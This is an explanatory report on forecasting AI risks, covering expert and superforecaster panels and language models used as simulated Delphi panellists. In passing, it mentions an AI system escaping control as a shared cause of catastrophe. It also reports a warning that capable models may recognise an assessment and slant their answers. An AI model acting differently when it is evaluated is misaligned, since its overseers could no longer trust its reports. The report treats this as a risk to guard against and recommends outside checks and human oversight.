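The monthly expert panel that Murphy and colleagues set up for the Forecasting Research Institute also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey, from May and June 2026, covered AI harms. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%.

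For a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, the experts' answer depended on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking about each scenario separately shows how much of the risk estimate depends on how fast experts expect technology to progress. Two experts could agree on every figure in this table and still give very different overall estimates because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't.

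The survey includes forecasts that can soon be checked. For 2026, the experts expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. They also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because the models were already out, so anyone who had correctly expected governments to step in that summer got no credit for it.

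### What a 10% chance of catastrophe can mean

These results help interpret the study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters', and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Self-selection, and the rule that panellists rated only their own specialities, may have raised the figures further. Several of the risks also have no past cases from which to estimate a base rate.

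The 272 experts' figures are high compared with those of the standing panel. The panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by then, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. The 272 experts gave 21.5% to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with the same financial threshold but a threshold of one million deaths instead of 50.

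Part of the difference comes from the questions. The Delphi study also counted intangible catastrophes, such as a global collapse of democracy. Its panellists may have added up losses over five years, whereas the standing panel considered single events. The Delphi study also reports means, while the standing panel reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, but the published figures don't show how much remains unexplained.

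Saeri and colleagues write that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since a panel's 10% would agree with a platform's 1%. They find tournaments harder to compare, because tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 were for events killing about 800 million people rather than one million. Different deadlines also make forecasts harder to compare. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a collection of platform forecasts, lists a 44% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070, which is higher than the figure for a disaster a tenth as costly with an earlier deadline.

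A 10% estimate from this panel is therefore best read as a sign that specialists take the risk seriously, not as the rate at which such catastrophes happen. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a figure of 21.5%, but the panel's own interval of 17% to 26% does not support precision to a decimal place. If the whole panel was too worried, the interval would not show it.

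Saeri and colleagues call the figures summaries of belief, but they also compare the 10% with the limits used in risk governance and conclude that a risk that high would be intolerable. This comparison is valid only if the belief is roughly accurate. Their practical conclusion may hold even if it isn't, because a government that would act on a 1% chance of a million deaths doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 10%. The difference does matter to a government deciding how many billions to spend.

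Even in 2030, it may be unclear whether the panel's estimates were accurate. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in that time would be 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 15%, so a catastrophe-free period would be evidence against the estimates. If all 18 depended on a single cause, such as one very capable AI system escaping control, the chance would be 90%, and a catastrophe-free period would be very weak evidence. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated, so the chance would be somewhere between these two figures.

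### Forecasters or specialists?

People who would leave probability estimates to forecasters can cite the laboratory trial and the superforecasters' records. Forecasters also have less of a stake in the subject. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, so the answers from a panel of safety specialists partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

The case for specialists is that forecasting elections well is weak evidence that someone can forecast a technology without precedent. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things happened in the past, which works well except when something new happens. That may be why they gave the Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance. They also can't forecast a harm that nobody has described to them.

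Specialists and forecasters were about equally accurate in the tournament overall, which gives little reason to prefer either group but suggests that a council loses little by using both. Specialists could describe how the chatbot might hurt a pupil and what the early signs would be. Both groups could then read the specialists' reasons and estimate the probabilities separately. If the counsellors say 10% and the forecasters 1%, the council should publish both figures and find out which step in the counsellors' account the forecasters doubt.

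### Three different skills

Nearly all of this evidence is about how well panels estimate probabilities. Identifying harms and judging their severity are different skills, and a panel can be good at one skill and poor at another. The biologists may have been right that troubleshooting virus experiments was a skill worth watching, even though they were wrong by years about when AI would acquire it. The virologists could presumably say which viruses would be deadliest, but they greatly overestimated beginners' abilities.

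Identifying harms and estimating their probabilities are different skills, so they need separate tests. To test the first, the council can compare the panel's list of harms with what goes wrong in the first year. If 13 of 15 incidents were on the list, the panel identified harms well, even if its probabilities were poor. But a panel could get the same result by listing every harm it can imagine, so the council should also count how many listed harms didn't occur.

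The council can check the factual part of severity, such as how many days of school an affected pupil missed. For the part that depends on values, it can only check whether the panel's ratings match those of the pupils and parents concerned and whether specialists agree with one another, neither of which can be inferred from a low Brier score. Child-protection staff often disagree with one another.

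### When an estimate gets old

The 272 experts first answered in September 2025, and fifteen months later the systems they had in mind are out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks.

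The passage of time can also lower a forecast. If a risk had a 10% chance over five years, spread evenly, and nothing happened in the first 15 months, the chance for the remaining 45 is 1 − 0.9<sup>0.75</sup>, or 7.6%. Stronger models may have raised the risk by more than this drop, and new laws may have lowered it further. "Business as usual" in December 2026 already includes measures that did not exist when the panel answered. Nobody can work out the net effect from the old answers, so quoting the 10% as a current estimate is a mistake.

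A panel's broad views about AI can last a year or more, but its forecasts about a specific capability may be out of date within a month. The standing panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The second survey also asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

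A calendar alone is thus a poor guide to when a panel should answer again. The council could agree in advance on events that trigger a new round, and on which questions each one reopens:

| What has changed | What to ask again |
|---|---|
| AI reaches a capability that the panel had assumed was years away | Every estimate that depended on it |
| The supplier replaces the model, or younger pupils get access | Probabilities, and severity for the new age group |
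| A safeguard or law starts, stops or fails | Probabilities with and without it |
| A harm occurs that nobody had listed | The list of harms first, then the ratings |
| A trial or audit contradicts a figure in the briefing pack | The estimates based on that figure |

The council should still set a latest date, such as the start of each school year, in case nobody notices a trigger. Jackson and colleagues argue that keeping risk models up to date requires institutions that can maintain them. For the council, one named official who checks the table every month could be enough.

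The new round should include as many of the original panellists as possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that questioning the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, and to show who responds sensibly to new evidence. If the panel were entirely new, the council couldn't tell whether a higher estimate meant that the risk had risen or that it had recruited more worried people. Panellists should answer before they see their old figures, because it is easy to leave those unchanged.

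## Language models in place of panellists

Calling a panel back whenever something changes takes a lot of specialists' time. Some assessors have therefore tried asking language models to answer the questionnaire as experts would. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that it tried this because few people know both AI and the field of harm.

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each had to give about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then repeat the exercise after a discussion. This covered only one of the nine kinds of attack that the researchers wanted to assess. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They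 repeated the nine-expert study with simulated experts in 11 minutes, for $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

### How a simulated panel works

For each simulated expert, the organisers first write a persona, which is a short description of the expert's job, experience and way of thinking. For the homework chatbot, one persona might be a child psychiatrist with ten years on a crisis ward and another an engineer who builds content filters. The language model receives one persona at a time, with the question and the briefing material, and produces an estimate, a range and written reasons. The rounds then follow the usual Delphi steps, except that another copy of the model acts as mediator and writes the summary that the personas see before they revise.

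Lorenz and Fritz write the estimate of persona *j* in round *r* as

$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = M\left(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)}\right)$$

where M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence, π<sub>j</sub> the persona and F the feedback from the previous round. The organisers can change one of these and keep the rest fixed, for example to find out how much a single document in the briefing pack affects the answer. They can't do that with people, who don't forget a document they have read.

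The personas add less variety than their job titles suggest. They usually run on the same language model, so they share its errors, which averaging can't remove. In the rerun of the nine-expert study, different personas on the same model gave first-round estimates 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. Feedback reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only to 4.4. In another test, replacing the five specialists with five identical forecasters changed the average estimates by only two or three points. A council that wants a range of views should therefore use models from several companies before it writes more personas.

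### Nine experts and five personas

The nine-expert study, which some later papers cite under Steve Barrett's name, is the most detailed comparison of real and simulated experts on an AI risk. It concerned ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. The experts estimated the number of criminal groups, their attempts per year, the damage per attack and the probabilities that the steps of an attack succeed. They made these estimates for AI systems at five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task the system could complete in a hacking test.

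Superforecasters led the experts' discussion between the two rounds. Five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions, but only once, because a second round had not noticeably improved their estimates in early trials. The results compare like this:

| | Nine human experts | Five simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Used as the reference | Within 6% of the humans on average, never more than 15% away |
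| Quantities | Used as the reference | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Differences between panellists | Larger | Smaller |
| Uncertainty about total risk as AI gets more capable | Extreme outcomes become more prominent | No clear pattern |
| Total risk as AI gets more capable | Always rises | Sometimes falls |

The two panels' probabilities matched closely partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and both panels started from the same estimates for a world without AI, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Quantities have no upper limit, and the human experts also disagreed much more about them.

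Underestimates compound because the risk model multiplies quantities together. If a simulated panel put three quantities at half the human figure, its total would be an eighth of the human total. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. The gap grew with the difficulty of the hacking task, so it was largest for the most capable AI systems, for which assessors have the least other evidence.

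A fall in risk as AI improves contradicts the instructions, which stated that a system able to do a hard task could also do all the easier ones. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five levels. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have helped them keep their answers consistent.

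Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated estimates of total risk are too low, but they are assuming that the human estimates were nearer the truth, which nobody can check. For the other eight kinds of attack, they relied on simulated estimates, which one cybersecurity expert reviewed for implausible values. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Testing what nobody can observe

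Lorenz and Fritz looked for conditions that any reliable estimator should meet even when nobody knows the right answer. It should do well on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve with better evidence. They also compared simulated panels with human ones. Fritz also co-authored the nine-expert study, so the two projects are not fully independent.

For known answers, they used the published scores of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on three hacking tests. They hid one score at a time and had five personas estimate it from the others. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1:

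| Hacking test | Average error (points) | Error from guessing the average of the other scores | Correlation with names hidden | Correlation with names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The negative correlations are probably an effect of the method. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest, so guesses near that average are lower when the hidden score is higher. A similar effect occurs in the leave-one-out tests of expert weights that Cooke criticised. When the models had names and descriptions, their estimates were clearly better than simple guesses. They had not merely memorised the scores, because their errors were three to four times as large when the researchers asked for the Cybench scores without any context.

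These are good results on a narrow task. Language models' training data includes a great deal about how AI systems rank by ability, and the task doesn't involve people such as victims and criminals, or institutions such as schools. The personas also answered only once, so the results don't show whether feedback helps. They were overconfident too, as their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

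The comparison with human panels was more mixed. On the hacking puzzles from the earlier two-hour workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from those of group A, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. That is a close match with one group, but nobody knows which group was right. In the rerun of the ransomware study, the final medians for the most capable AI were:

| | Without AI | Nine human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
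|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year for the humans, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus. In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', but here Opus's figure is far higher than theirs. Assessors therefore can't correct simulated estimates by scaling them all up, because the direction of the error depends on the model.

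The third human panel had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, the human median was 120 mm and both simulated medians were about 65 mm. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human panels' near a known starting point and diverged from them further out.

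### Objections from the workshop

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop with 22 experts, where some participants worried that simulated experts were new and had little empirical support. There was also a strong desire to find out whether simulated experts work.

The most basic objection to using language models as panellists is that there are no known answers to check their estimates against. Human panels have the same problem, and their disagreements make them an unreliable standard for judging the models. The lack of known answers is therefore no reason to prefer people, but this doesn't show that the models can be trusted. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model against experiments, such as trials of how much AI helps novices. A simulated panel could make its forecasts before such a trial, as the virologists and superforecasters did.

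Simulated estimates also depend on the model's training data. Jackson and colleagues cite research by Selby and colleagues in which language models leaned towards well-represented contexts and differed from one another. Organisers can supply newer evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent ice measurements to the briefing, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%, though the researchers don't claim that this was the right amount. Without such evidence, models may miss change altogether. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* used older models, such as GPT-4o, to simulate the answers to a yearly survey of security staff from 2017 to 2025, and the results barely followed the changes in the real answers.

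Using language models as panellists is also circular, because they are estimating the risks of systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise an assessment and give slanted answers. This matters most for questions about whether AI could escape human control, and much less for questions about the error rate of a city's fraud software. The researchers recommend outside checks, several different methods and human oversight. Using models from several companies is also sensible, but it won't reveal a bias that all the models share.

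A language model's estimates may lack legitimacy even when they are accurate. Policymakers may accept a figure from a human panel but reject the same figure from a machine. Jackson and colleagues propose combining the two and being open about the method. This may win the trust of officials who care mainly about accuracy, but it doesn't help when people object to who is making the judgement.

### Child welfare, rights and gender

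Nobody seems to have compared a simulated panel with child-welfare, human-rights or gender specialists. The closest evidence is about models that grade single chatbot replies, which is a different task from estimating how often a harm will occur.

In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), three language models judged whether replies were safe and appropriate for a child. They agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. All three may apply the same mistaken standard, so their agreement doesn't show that their judgments are correct. *CAREBench* (2026) also has three models rate replies, in this case on whether they make a risk to a child "more actionable". A bare refusal would presumably pass, although the practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed often saw refusals as harmful.

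Two mental-health studies compared models with specialists. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts judged whether the counsellor's replies in 100 dialogues were harmful. They agreed in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, which means that chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly 64% to 80%. The model caught over 91% of the replies that the experts called harmful, so it must also have flagged many of the relatively few they considered harmless. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four models found 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

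Simulated panels will probably do worse on these subjects than on cybersecurity. Hacking tests have published scores, whereas much of what a women's shelter knows about abuse never reaches a police file or a website. A model that leans towards well-represented contexts may know little about a woman in rural Nigeria who shares a phone with her abuser. Many harms to children also build up slowly, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does not claim to cover diffuse risks that develop through a chain of effects over time.

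Some questions are about a person's own situation. The six security professionals in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* described how their own workplaces used AI, and their answers varied widely. Their simulated versions had the same job titles and industries but mostly gave moderate, textbook answers. The council could write a persona of a mother who lost her benefits by mistake, but its answers would be a plausible story, not testimony. The persona couldn't reveal that the city's letters arrived in a language the mother doesn't read unless somebody had already written that down.

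Predicting people's answers accurately does not give them a say. If a model predicted perfectly how claimants would rate the severity of a six-week suspension, the council would know their answer, but the claimants would still have had no chance to object to the question, change their minds or hold the council to its word. The case for simulation is stronger for factual questions, such as how many of the families that the software flags have done nothing wrong.

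### Smaller jobs for a language model

Testing a draft questionnaire is probably the safest use of language models, because people still give the answers used in the assessment. In the ransomware study, for example, the briefing sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. In the rerun, four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to the wording, which arguably supported multiplying the figures. After they clarified it, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

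The lower figure is 70% below the higher one, which matches the largest shortfall in the original comparison. The same ambiguity may explain part of that shortfall, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, a trial run costing a few dollars could have exposed the problem before nine experts spent weeks on the questions. But the organisers would have had to read Claude Opus's intermediate reasoning, because the model left the multiplication out of its written reasons.

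Summarising panellists' reasons needs more care, because a summary can change the next round of answers. In the same rerun, the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the others. That estimate came from the only Opus persona that had read the question as intended. The persona then cut its figure from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom". Organisers should therefore check that a summary includes the minority's argument, and keep the original comments available.

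Models can also sort large numbers of comments cheaply. Lorenz and Fritz paid less than $12 to have a model label 1,862 written reasons by type of argument. But the labels explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained. When asked about the number of criminal groups, the two simulated panels named the same kinds of obstacle, yet their estimates differed more than sixfold. Sorting is useful for finding arguments that the organisers overlooked, but not for working out why panellists chose their numbers.

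Between human rounds, the council might also rerun a simulated panel each month with new incident reports and ask its specialists to look again if the estimates move sharply. The specialists should see the simulated estimates, like their own earlier ones, only after they have answered.
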